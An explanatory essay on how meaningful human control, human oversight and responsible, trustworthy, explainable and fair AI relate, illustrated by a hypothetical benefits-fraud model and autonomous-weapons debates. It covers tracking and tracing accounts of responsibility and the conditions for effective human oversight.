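# Meaningful human control, human oversight, and responsible, trustworthy, explainable and fair AI: how the terms relate

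## The terms and the problems they were coined for

Meaningful human control, human oversight, explainable AI, fair AI, responsible AI and trustworthy AI are six terms for what people want from an artificial intelligence system before they let it affect anyone's life. They appear together in laws, company principles and research papers, often as if they were interchangeable, but they have different origins. Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced "meaningful human control", research on human oversight builds on decades of work with pilots and plant operators, and the European Union did much to popularize "trustworthy AI".

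### A flagged claim

In a hypothetical benefits office, a model compares each new claim with past ones and flags some as suspect. A caseworker opens every flagged claim and either confirms the flag, which stops the payment and starts an investigation, or dismisses it. A member of the council that runs the office wants to know whether this is responsible AI.

Nobody can answer that question as it stands, because it combines at least five questions. Does the caseworker understand why the model flagged this claim? Can she overturn the flag in practice as well as on paper? Does the model flag honest claimants from some groups more often than honest claimants from others? When a wrong flag leaves a family without money, who answers for it: the caseworker, her manager, or the firm that sold the model? Does the system work well enough that the office should rely on it?

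The caseworker could tell the council a good deal about the first two questions. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (not being exhausted or drunk, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. A tired caseworker with a long queue may not be an effective overseer, even if she has a button for overturning flags.

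She can say much less about how errors are distributed among claimants. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) includes recognising discriminatory outputs among overseers' duties, and she might well notice a flag openly based on a claimant's nationality. But she sees claims one at a time, and a skewed error rate shows up only across many of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives monitoring fairness between groups as an example of longer-term oversight, which uses aggregate data over days or weeks. In the benefits office, somebody else would probably be responsible for that monitoring, if anyone is.

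### Six terms

Explainable AI means models and methods meant to let people understand why a system gave an output. Machine-learning researchers popularized the term in response to the opacity of their own models. A model can be accurate even when the people who built it cannot say why it flagged one claim and passed the next. An explanation method might show the caseworker that a recent change of address and an irregular income had the most influence on the output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes researchers in the field as trying to improve people's understanding of the AI so that person and machine make better decisions together. Only experiments can show whether better understanding leads to better decisions.

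Fair AI is AI whose errors or benefits do not fall unjustifiably on some groups. This too became a technical term among machine-learning researchers, who often measure it by comparing error rates, such as the share of honest claimants in each group that a model flags. They were responding to models that reproduce discrimination. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) gives biased recruitment algorithms as an example. Error rates cannot establish whether a difference between groups is unjustifiable, because that is a moral judgement.

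Human oversight consists of people assigned to monitor an AI system in use and to intervene when it risks causing harm. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and Gaube and colleagues point to decades of such research in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Oversight addresses the risks that remain after engineers have done what they can. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to set it up deliberately by designating people, training them and giving them a place in its structure. They worry most about badly designed oversight, which gives a person responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. A caseworker who must defend every dismissal in writing, but need not defend a confirmation, is already partly in that position.

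Meaningful human control is the demand that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons and that some person can properly bear responsibility for it (philosophers have since turned this into two conditions, tracking and tracing). The term began in arms control. The British government had assured parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, while a Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that having an aircraft fire based solely on its own sensors would be a small technical step, and lawful if the controlling system respected the laws of war. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons policy, compared the two statements and observed that a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. The word "meaningful" was meant to require more than that. Article 36 (2016)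 later gave two premises for the demand: that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button on a computer's indication, without knowing what is going on, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

The NGO wanted control over individual attacks. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that the phrase was becoming common without the words "individual attacks", so some readers could take it to mean control over weapon systems and others control over their critical functions. The phrase is now also used outside the military, and Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* places it in debates on self-driving cars and medical AI. In the benefits office, too, who has control depends on what is being controlled. The caseworker would control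 each stopped payment, a manager or the vendor would control how suspicious a claim must look before the model flags it, and the council controls whether to hunt for fraud in this way at all.

Responsible AI is a label for the practices and principles by which organisations develop and use AI responsibly. This definition is circular, and its content depends on who writes the principles. Companies and research bodies popularised the label. It usually refers to the conduct of the people who build and deploy a system more than to the system itself, which suits an organisation that needs one policy for many products. The label is used in both medicine and defence. Gaube and colleagues, using diagnostic radiology as an example, call oversight a pillar of the infrastructure for responsible AI. The United States has led a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence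 and Autonomy, whose terms Project Ploughshares criticises as vague.

Trustworthy AI is a label for AI that has a listed set of properties said to merit trust. The term comes mainly from EU policy. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines under which trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust and meet seven requirements, one of which includes human oversight. Governments wanted to encourage the use of AI, and the policy problem was to say which kind. The lists of requirements differ, and Kowald and colleagues use six. An old objection to the word "trustworthy" is that trust belongs between people. Passengers rely on an aeroplane because they suppose that competent people tested it, but few would call the aeroplane itself trustworthy. Asking whether a system deserves reliance avoids this objection.

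### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight and control use the same terms for a person's role. A person is in the loop if she must approve each decision before it takes effect, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while she supervises and may step in. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classified robotic weapons this way and added a third category, "out of the loop", for weapons that select targets and use force with no human input.

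The caseworker is in the loop, since no payment stops until she confirms the flag. If the office changes the software so that flagged payments stop overnight and she can restore them in the morning, she is on the loop. The model and the screen are the same, and her workload may be too, but if she doesn't review a flag, the family now goes without money instead of continuing to be paid.

The loop terms specify a person's place in a procedure but not how well that person performs the role. Human Rights Watch recognised this early, and counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous where the supervision was too limited to matter. Its report cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but wrote that an operator who merely rubber-stamps an engagement provides no effective oversight. The same applies to someone in the loop who confirms every flag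 within seconds. Usage also varies. For Kowald and colleagues, people in the loop can intervene in decisions but need not approve each one, and people on the loop may intervene by redesigning the system. Two organisations that both report a "human in the loop" may therefore be describing different jobs.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even a diligent caseworker can develop it, because a model she has found right many times gives her some reason to expect that it is right again, and each check takes time she owes to the rest of the queue. Article 36's example of the "fire" button describes a similar failure under worse conditions, and Project Ploughshares reads the word "meaningful" as a sign of broad agreement that simply approving what an AI suggests is not enough. Scepticism does not fully solve the problem, because human overseers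 can bring in errors and biases of their own, as Gaube and colleagues note. The caseworker would do so if she dismissed flags mainly on claimants whose stories she found sympathetic.

Having a human in the loop also matters for deciding who is responsible for a mistake. Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot could be held responsible for an unlawful attack by a fully autonomous weapon. It judged that holding any of the people or firms liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that nobody could punish the robot. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour came between people's decisions and the harm. The gap can remain even when a person approves the machine's output. In the benefits office, the caseworker confirmed the flag and her name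 is on the file, but if she had no way of knowing that the flag was wrong, or no time to find out, her name gives the office somebody to blame who cannot fairly be held responsible.

### Three kinds of term

"Explainable" and "fair" describe properties of a model. "Human oversight" and "meaningful human control" describe relations between people and a system. "Responsible" and "trustworthy" are overall judgements, or the names of programmes meant to earn such a judgement.

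The sorting determines what an investigator has to examine. To compare the model's error rates between groups, an analyst needs its flags and the truth about a large number of claims, but doesn't need to meet the caseworker. To judge the oversight, somebody has to visit the office and examine the software, the training, the hours available and the rules on who may overrule whom. Gaube and colleagues divide these conditions into human, technical and organisational factors. If the vendor sells the same model to a second office with half the staff, its error rates will carry over to the extent that the claimants are similar, but the first office's oversight will not. A verdict of "trustworthy" also requires a list of requirements and a decision about what counts as meeting them.

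The line between properties of a machine and its relations to people is blurred. Explainability depends on who receives the explanation, since an engineer may be satisfied with a ranking of weighted factors that the caseworker learns nothing from. Fairness also depends on the people using the system. If caseworkers catch wrong flags more readily for some groups than for others, the office's error rates will be uneven even if the model's are even. Conversely, Article 36 counts predictable, reliable and transparent technology among the elements of human control, which makes that relation depend partly on properties of the machine.

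These overlaps make the terms hard to classify, but the more serious problem is in judging whether a system meets them. "Responsible" and "trustworthy" are umbrella terms that each cover several distinct requirements, and a requirement can lose its purpose when it is grouped with others, as oversight shows most clearly. Kowald and colleagues, working from lists of requirements for trustworthy AI, define the problem under "human agency and oversight" as sustaining the autonomy of the people whom AI affects. Gaube and colleagues want oversight to mitigate risk, and would judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Article 36 wants a human to make the legal judgement on each attack.

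In the benefits office, these views give the caseworker three different jobs. On the first view, her job is to give claimants some real influence over what happens to them, which probably means talking to them. On the second, it is to catch wrong flags, which she could do without speaking to a single claimant. On the third, she must reach her own decision under benefits law and be able to defend it, even where the model would have reached the same one. She might be excellent at catching errors but no help to a claimant who wants to contest a correct but harsh decision. If the office cites her role as proof that its AI is responsible, it still hasn't specified which of these jobs she has.

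Meeting one requirement on a list may not mean meeting the others, though listing them together can suggest that it does. If the model explains its flags, the caseworker may still be unable to correct the wrong ones. If she reviews every flag, the results may be no fairer, and there may still be nobody responsible for them. Whether one requirement brings another is sometimes a matter of logic and sometimes depends on how people behave when they use the system.

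## Philosophical accounts of meaningful human control

Article 36 asked for meaningful human control without saying much about what would count as having it. Many states nevertheless took to the phrase quickly. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) suggests they did so because it left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid the old dispute over what "autonomous" means. These advantages don't help an engineer build a system that people control.

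In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control. They took their two conditions, tracking and tracing, from philosophical work on free will and knowledge. Much of the later literature builds on these conditions or objects to them.

### The responsibility gap

In 2018 an automated car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, lists the parties who might be held responsible for her death: the car's designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed such cars on public roads, and Uber. Each contributed to it, but it is less clear that any of them had the knowledge and control people normally require before blaming someone. If none did, there is a responsibility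 gap.

Formally naming a person as responsible does not close such a gap, and it may not satisfy a court. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that this responsibility may be hard to enforce against a person who lacked these.

Responsibility can also mean more than deserving blame. Kozlovski discusses an imagined HR executive, Herbert, who rejects an applicant on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons and Herbert justifiably believes that it is sound. He is not accountable, in the sense of deserving blame, because he could not know that he was discriminating. He is not answerable either, because he cannot explain why the applicant was unsuitable. Nor can anyone attribute the discrimination to his values and call him a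 racist because of it.

Philosophers dispute whether such gaps exist. A sceptic could say that Herbert's employer chose the system and can answer for that choice. Kozlovski describes the theory of meaningful human control as neutral on the dispute, because it has the practical aim of making sure that somebody meets the conditions for responsibility before anything goes wrong.

### Guidance control

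The debate about free will begins from a similar worry. If genes, upbringing and brain chemistry cause what people do, it is hard to see how anyone controls their own actions. Libertarians (in the philosophical sense) reply that humans have a special power to escape such causes, while sceptics conclude that nobody is ever responsible. Neither view helps much in thinking about machines. If responsibility depends on a power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine seems to destroy some responsibility, and if nobody is ever responsible, there is no responsibility to preserve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore start from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, if those causes are of the right kind.

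In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of the right kind of control, which they call guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help and accept that he ought to go out, but stay indoors because his phobia makes him unresponsive to that reason. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's.

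Owning a process means taking responsibility for it, which does not require control over every step. A woman who settles an important question by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on a result she knows is random, so she cannot blame the coin afterwards. The process she owns includes the coin, which is outside her head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly treat an autonomous system, with its operators and interfaces, as part of the process through which people act. In their account, responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition and ownership the tracing condition.

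### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan is watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While she makes coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same two men. She returns, unaware of the switch, sees Federer reach match point, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she does not know that he won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. On Nozick's view, a belief amounts to knowledge only if it would have changed with the facts.

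The same test works for a machine. Let R be a relevant human reason and B the behaviour it calls for. In the simplest case, a system tracks R if two conditionals are true:

- If R held, the system would do B.
- If R did not hold, the system would not do B.

Both claims concern situations that may never arise, so a good record cannot establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a classifier that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. It turned out to respond to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The model in the benefits office would have the same defect if it flagged people for having recently moved house. Its flags could be right for years if fraudulent claimants moved more often than honest ones, but it would still not be tracking fraud.

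The condition requires a weapon to respond to facts as well as reasons. If there were children at the target, the system would have to detect them and hold fire, because the people who deployed it would see the children's presence as a reason not to shoot. A probabilistic system can meet the condition, but someone has to decide how reliable its responses must be for its purpose.

The definition does not specify whose reasons count, except that they must be human. The operator's reasons may matter less than those of designers, legislators or policy-makers. For instance, an automated car should obey traffic law even if its passenger would prefer otherwise. The reasons can be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because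 it responds to her reasons and she is clearly culpable.

This example is awkward for the definition, which refers to relevant *moral* reasons. The commander has control if "relevant" refers to what she in fact wants, but not if it refers to what she ought to take into account, although nobody doubts that she is responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to remove an ambiguity from the account and, according to Kozlovski, proposes that tracking should concern normative reasons (good reasons for acting) instead of motivating reasons (those people actually act on). That brings control closer to good conduct, but it also seems to imply that the commander's weapon was out of control while it did exactly what she wanted.

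### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been incapable of driving properly at the time, but responsibility for the crash still traces back to him, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If somebody had drugged his tea, it would trace back to that person instead.

When an autonomous system is involved in an accident, responsibility can trace back to several people. Modern airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, and by default pilots defer to them in a split-second emergency. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and is later locked into a manoeuvre that causes an accident, he may be responsible. If the fault was that a designer did not properly understand the system, the designer may be responsible. Designers therefore have a duty to make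 such checks possible.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system who understands, or is in a position to understand, two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately hold him or her to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they have all the required understanding, but the condition is not met because no one person has all of it. The same could happen in the benefits office if the vendor's engineers knew how often the model was wrong, but the caseworker, who accepts that catching errors is her job, believed that it was rarely wrong.

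One person may struggle to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including how accurate it is, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take over its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do all this just because a procedure requires it. They want training that makes it possible. They also see tracing as a way to prevent harm, as well as to find who is to blame, because a person who understands a system and feels responsible for it can act early.

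The wording is weaker than this ambition. Someone who could have read the manual but did not was still "in a position to understand" the system. It may be fair to blame him, but the manual did not help him prevent anything. The framework also leaves open how much understanding is enough. Kozlovski asks whether it suffices to know how a system typically behaves or whether someone must know its inner logic. He says the framework is deliberately vague so that people can adapt it to different settings. The same vagueness could let a lenient organisation decide that it meets the framework's requirements.

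### Control with and without a person in the loop

A person in the loop may contribute to neither condition. Article 36's operator, who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, would do the same if the computer indicated a school bus, so he doesn't make the system more responsive to reasons. He also doesn't know what the system can do. Even with a human approving every action, the system meets both conditions only if the machine already responds to the right reasons and somebody else understands it and accepts responsibility.

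Suppose the benefits office pays a heating supplement automatically to every claimant over seventy. Nobody looks at individual payments. The software would not pay a claimant who was sixty-five, and if the council changed the age limit, an official would update the rule. That official understands what the software does and knows she must answer for it. The system plausibly passes both tests, though nobody is in or on the loop.

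Peter Asaro and others hold that meaningful human control of weapons requires a human to take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda replies that commanders can keep control without such a decision if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, because they will then release a weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller need not be close to the action in time or space. But they judged in 2018 that robots at the time could not make the distinctions the law requires on an unstructured battlefield, and that existing procedures did not guarantee that commanders understood the robots.

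Whether a system is under meaningful human control depends on its surroundings as well as its design. A vehicle that cannot safely interact with cyclists may be under control on a road where separate lanes keep cyclists away from it. Designers can therefore satisfy the tracking condition by making the task easier or by making the system more capable.

### Proximal and distal reasons

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later tried to specify which reasons a system should track by ordering them by their distance from an action. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain this distance in terms of time and breadth. A driver's intention to brake now is a proximal reason, while her plan to get home safely is a distal one, as are values, institutional norms and role commitments.

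A self-driving car can respond correctly to proximal reasons and still fail to respond to distal ones. It may slow down, merge and yield to pedestrians as it should while ignoring the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. For example, it might take an icy mountain road to save ten minutes and brake correctly on every bend, so a test of its braking alone would not reveal the failure.

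Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that such a car should respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy is on her way home and wants to drive manually, so the car gives her control. A few minutes later, it detects an obstruction and finds that she is not slowing down. Her wish to drive now conflicts with safety, a more distal reason, so the car takes back control.

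The rule works well for Lucy because the more distal reason is also clearly more important. It helps less when two distal reasons conflict, such as her wish for a quiet route home and the city's wish to keep traffic out of residential streets. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. Baum and colleagues apply the scale to AI agents, which perform too many small actions for anyone to review each one, and propose that people specify the distal reasons in advance, a form of oversight they call anticipatory.

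### Four properties for designers

An engineer cannot implement "track the relevant human moral reasons" as it stands. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore derive four properties that a combined system of people and AI should have:

- It has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI stays within it.
- The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations.
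- A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
- There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The phrase "operational design domain" comes from the car industry, where it refers to the conditions, such as road type and weather, for which engineers have designed an automated driving function. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical ones. A person can use a hammer as a weapon but ought not to, and designers should distinguish just as clearly between what an AI system can do and what it ought to do.

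One of their two scenarios is a hiring system. Applicants record video interviews, and software scores them on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark and hopes for a more diverse workforce, but neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores. If the software learns to give higher scores to people who resemble the current staff, it may well fail to track the employer's wish for diversity. And if the employer made a recruiter answer for the shortlist without letting her examine or change the scores, her responsibility would exceed her ability and authority. In the benefits office, the rule on proportionate responsibility would protect a caseworker who is blamed for wrong flags but has no time to check the flags.

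Saying what each property rules out is easier than showing that having all four is enough. An interdisciplinary group derived them by brainstorming from the tracking and tracing conditions, then illustrated them with scenarios. This is a sensible way to turn a theory into requirements, but it provides no evidence that systems built to meet them cause less harm or leave fewer responsibility gaps. Meeting them also would not make a system ethical. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful human control a "necessary but not sufficient condition for a system to be morally or societally good". A council could, for example, have meaningful control over software that enforces a cruel benefits rule.

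### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski raises a problem that more careful design might not solve. The theory requires a system to respond to the balance of reasons, but sometimes that balance does not favour any single action. He calls this reasons underdetermination, and illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If neither career is better, they still do not seem exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for most people it would not.

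Kozlovski tests three proposals for tracking against such cases. Veluwenkamp's restriction to normative reasons does not help, because the good reasons are often the ones that fail to settle the choice. It also has a strange consequence. If a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, he has no good reason to go, which seems to imply that the car should refuse. A moral operational design domain could prevent this by keeping the car from evaluating its passenger's destination, but the reasons that remain inside the domain can still conflict without any one outweighing the others. Kozlovski also objects to resolving such conflicts by giving each reason on the proximity scale a numerical value, because this invents a unit of measurement that may not exist. He imagines soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages. Their officer might negotiate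 with them or punish them, but a program that assigned a number to every grievance and calculated the best response would be absurd.

He is right about the numbers, but they may undermine tracking less than he suggests. A system can respond to reasons even when those reasons don't single out one action. If new facts made punishing the soldiers plainly wrong, a system that tracked the officer's reasons would drop that option, and if several options remained acceptable, it could list them all. Nozick's two conditionals are too simple for such cases, but the test still works if it requires the set of acceptable actions to change with the reasons. Tracking cannot determine which action in that set to choose or who is entitled to choose it.

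Tracing is harder to satisfy. Suppose a system recommends giving a donated organ to patient A instead of patient B, and cites A's age. Other factors favour B, and the reasons overall do not settle the choice. A doctor who has to justify the decision to B's family needs to know what trade-offs the designers built in. Being told that A's age counted in A's favour, even if accurate, does not give her that information. Kozlovski considers several remedies. Designers could adopt one precise version of a vague criterion, or find a way to use Ruth Chang's idea that a person can create a reason for an option by committing to it. A system could also detect these cases and refer them to a human, but if such cases are common, a system that never made a recommendation in them would be of little use.

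When a case is referred to a doctor and either choice would be acceptable, her job is to choose and to stand behind her choice, rather than to catch an error. Her manager therefore could not judge how well she does it by counting the mistakes she corrects.

### Several demands under one phrase

So far, "meaningful" has described control that makes someone responsible, but other writers use the word differently. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) call for people to take part in critical stages of a system's operation in a way that lets them understand it, intervene and answer for it. They also report Scott Robbins's word-by-word analysis of "meaningful human control", which shows how much the phrase leaves open.

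"Meaningful" can apply to the human. A child in the driving seat of an automated car is human but not a suitable controller, and neither is a person without medical training in charge of software that reads X-rays. It can also apply to the control, as in Article 36's complaint about the "fire" button, or to what people should keep control over, such as the judgement of what makes a good job candidate. "Human" leaves open whether the controller is an operator, a designer, a government or the person affected by the decision. "Control" leaves open what is controlled, which might be the training data, the outputs or the choice to use AI at all. On some of these readings, a claimant's power to contest a decision is an important kind of control, but neither tracking nor tracing requires it.

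In their introduction to a research handbook, Abbink and colleagues find two ideals in the phrase "meaningful human control" and do not try to settle on one notion. The first ideal is that individuals keep control and moral responsibility within complex systems. The second is that society keeps some control over the development of technology. A system could satisfy the first and violate the second if competent, conscientious engineers built something the public had never wanted.

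Albrecht, Braun and colleagues give a much stricter reading in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*. They distinguish meaningful control from mere oversight by how immediately a person takes part in individual decisions. On their account, an operator with the necessary expertise must take part in every ethically weighty decision, because otherwise nobody can genuinely be responsible for the result. Meaningful human control is therefore incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. The requirement is hard to meet with underwater vehicles. Water absorbs radio waves, cables have a limited range and acoustic signals arrive late, so an operator ashore often cannot supervise what the vehicle does.

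Albrecht and colleagues rule out full autonomy where responsibility is essential, as they think it may be for weapons. Elsewhere, this kind of control may not be necessary, and if engineers could clearly demonstrate that a fully self-driving car was safe enough, it would be hard to find a remaining ethical objection. On the 2018 account, the same car could still be under meaningful human control. Supporters of the two accounts might agree on whether to allow the car but disagree completely about whether anyone controls it. A law that required "meaningful human control" without defining it could therefore permit the car or ban it.

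### Control set in advance

Wood (2026) argues that some demands for meaningful human control over weapons are in effect bans, because they imply that nobody may ever use an autonomous weapon autonomously. He defends some uses of "off the loop" weapons, which no human can guide or override after release. He argues that people can still exercise control beforehand, by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates and what it may attack, and by tying each deployment to a particular human decision. He calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what its user has decided, and he holds that only will-extending systems, as opposed to "will-offloading" ones, are inherently under meaningful human control.

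Wood also argues against the tracking condition, using the example of a thermostat that relies on sensors and machine learning to keep his office at what feels to him like 72°F. One day a colleague visits who may fall ill if the room is cold. Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. It has failed to respond to a moral reason that he had, but he thinks it absurd to say that it was out of his control. He was at fault for forgetting about his colleague when he set it.

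Whether this refutes the condition depends, as in the case of the unlawful attack, on which reasons count as relevant. If they are the reasons the user had in mind when he set the thermostat, the device tracked them and there is no counterexample. If they are the reasons he ought to have considered, the device failed to track them, yet Wood's verdict that he was in control still seems right, which would make the case a counterexample. A defender of the stricter reading could reply that a designer should care about the colleague's health whatever we call the failure. That is true, and it is a reason to design better thermostats, but it does not show that Wood had lost control of this one.

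Wood's argument is less secure for weapons than for thermostats. It assumes that states and soldiers act in good faith, which he defends by arguing that no rule would matter to people acting in bad faith. It also depends on how well a commander can predict what will happen after she releases a weapon. She can predict fairly well what it will meet during ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea. If she releases it in a city for a week, civilians will move in and out of the area she has specified, and the weapon will have to recognise them without help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for highly autonomous future weapons if their use is confined to the right kind of operation, so their position on weapons is closer to Wood's than his attack on tracking suggests.

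The remaining complaint is that the theory is too abstract to use. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) responds by reviewing work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, deriving principles that should apply in any field, and building a general framework on them. He finds that earlier schemes were too specific to their fields. Jonathan Kwik's scheme for weapons concentrates on the operator and leaves out the many other people who influence what a weapon does. Calvert's framework includes such people and arranges them by how close they are to the technology, so a regulator and a driver can both count as controllers of the same car.

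Calvert and colleagues had already gone further for cars, with a model that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Such a score could show when an employer has given a safety driver responsibility but little real influence. It cannot determine how much influence she should have compared with the manufacturer or regulator, or whose reasons the car should follow when they disagree.

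## Definitions of human oversight and the aims assigned to it

Research on human oversight starts from harm, while theories of meaningful human control start from responsibility. This makes oversight easier to define than control, at least when its only aim is to prevent harm.

### A working definition

In summer 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computing research centre, to discuss human oversight of AI. Gaube and colleagues, who took part, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its outputs and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

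To judge the caseworker's oversight by this standard, the council would need to know how many families wrongly lose money with her there, and how many would without her. Counting how often she overrules the model is not enough, since some of her overrides may be mistakes. The definition also leaves open who decides how much mitigation is "sufficient".

Gaube and colleagues separate the work itself from the work of overseeing it. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation's rules for doing the job. The oversight layer has its own task, people and rules, and sometimes its own technology. Their example is a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans. An emergency doctor who reads a scan with the software's help belongs to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a gradual decline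 in the model's accuracy belong to the oversight layer. One person can have roles in both layers. The caseworker has a task role when she decides a claim and an oversight role when she checks the model's flag. If the office measures only how many claims she closes each day, it may reward her for neglecting oversight.

Oversight may need several layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight uses evidence from many cases to change the model or the work around it, while compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. In the benefits office, the caseworker might provide real-time oversight, an analyst who notices a sudden rise in wrong flags might provide systemic oversight, and an official who can require the vendor to retrain the model might provide compliance oversight. These layers depend on one another, because the caseworker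 may be the first to notice something odd but cannot retrain the model. Dividing the work also has a risk. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template for documenting oversight on a hiring system, they found that responsibility could become diffuse between the two formally designated overseers.

They also distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. Handover requires a person to take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence, as the caseworker would if the software crashed. Error detection requires her to recognise inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires her to override wrong outputs and keep right ones well enough that she and the model together do better than either would alone.

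A caseworker can catch most of a model's errors without achieving synergy. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a model's 1,000 flags are wrong, and the caseworker would misjudge 150 of the same claims if she worked without the model. Using the model, she dismisses 60 of the wrong flags but also 80 of the correct ones. The office now misjudges 120 claims, compared with 100 if it had accepted every flag. Because some mistakes matter more than others, the council might accept some extra missed fraud to spare 60 honest families, but it should know that it is making that trade.

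### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for an effective overseer. It derives them from the purpose of oversight by asking what a person needs in order to mitigate a risk reliably. Such conditions are useful because harms can take months to count, and an office that appoints an overseer needs to know sooner whether she has any chance of success. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* later applied the four conditions to the design of overseers' screens.

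Causal power is the power to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. The caseworker has it if dismissing a flag releases the payment. She lacks it if the software flags the same claim again overnight, or if the fraud team ignores her dismissals. Sterz and colleagues call choices without this power pseudo-options. An unattractive option is still a real one, so a caseworker whose manager questions every dismissal keeps her causal power, although she may become reluctant to use it.

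Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The caseworker does not have to know everything about the model, but she may need social knowledge, for instance that farm workers' incomes normally vary with the season. Gaube and colleagues divide the problem into whether the right information reaches the overseer, whether she notices it and whether she interprets it correctly. Even a well-informed caseworker may misinterpret a file if she sees the model's flag first, because the flag can draw her attention to whatever supports it. One remedy is to show her the model's output only after she has made up her own mind. Her knowledge may also fade over the years, since relying on a model gives her less practice in judging claims without one.

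Self-control means that an overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Both boredom and exhaustion can undermine it. Sterz and colleagues imagine a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. A more accurate model can therefore make oversight harder, since rare errors encourage automation bias. Telling overseers to concentrate will not help much if the job demands attention for longer than anyone can sustain it.

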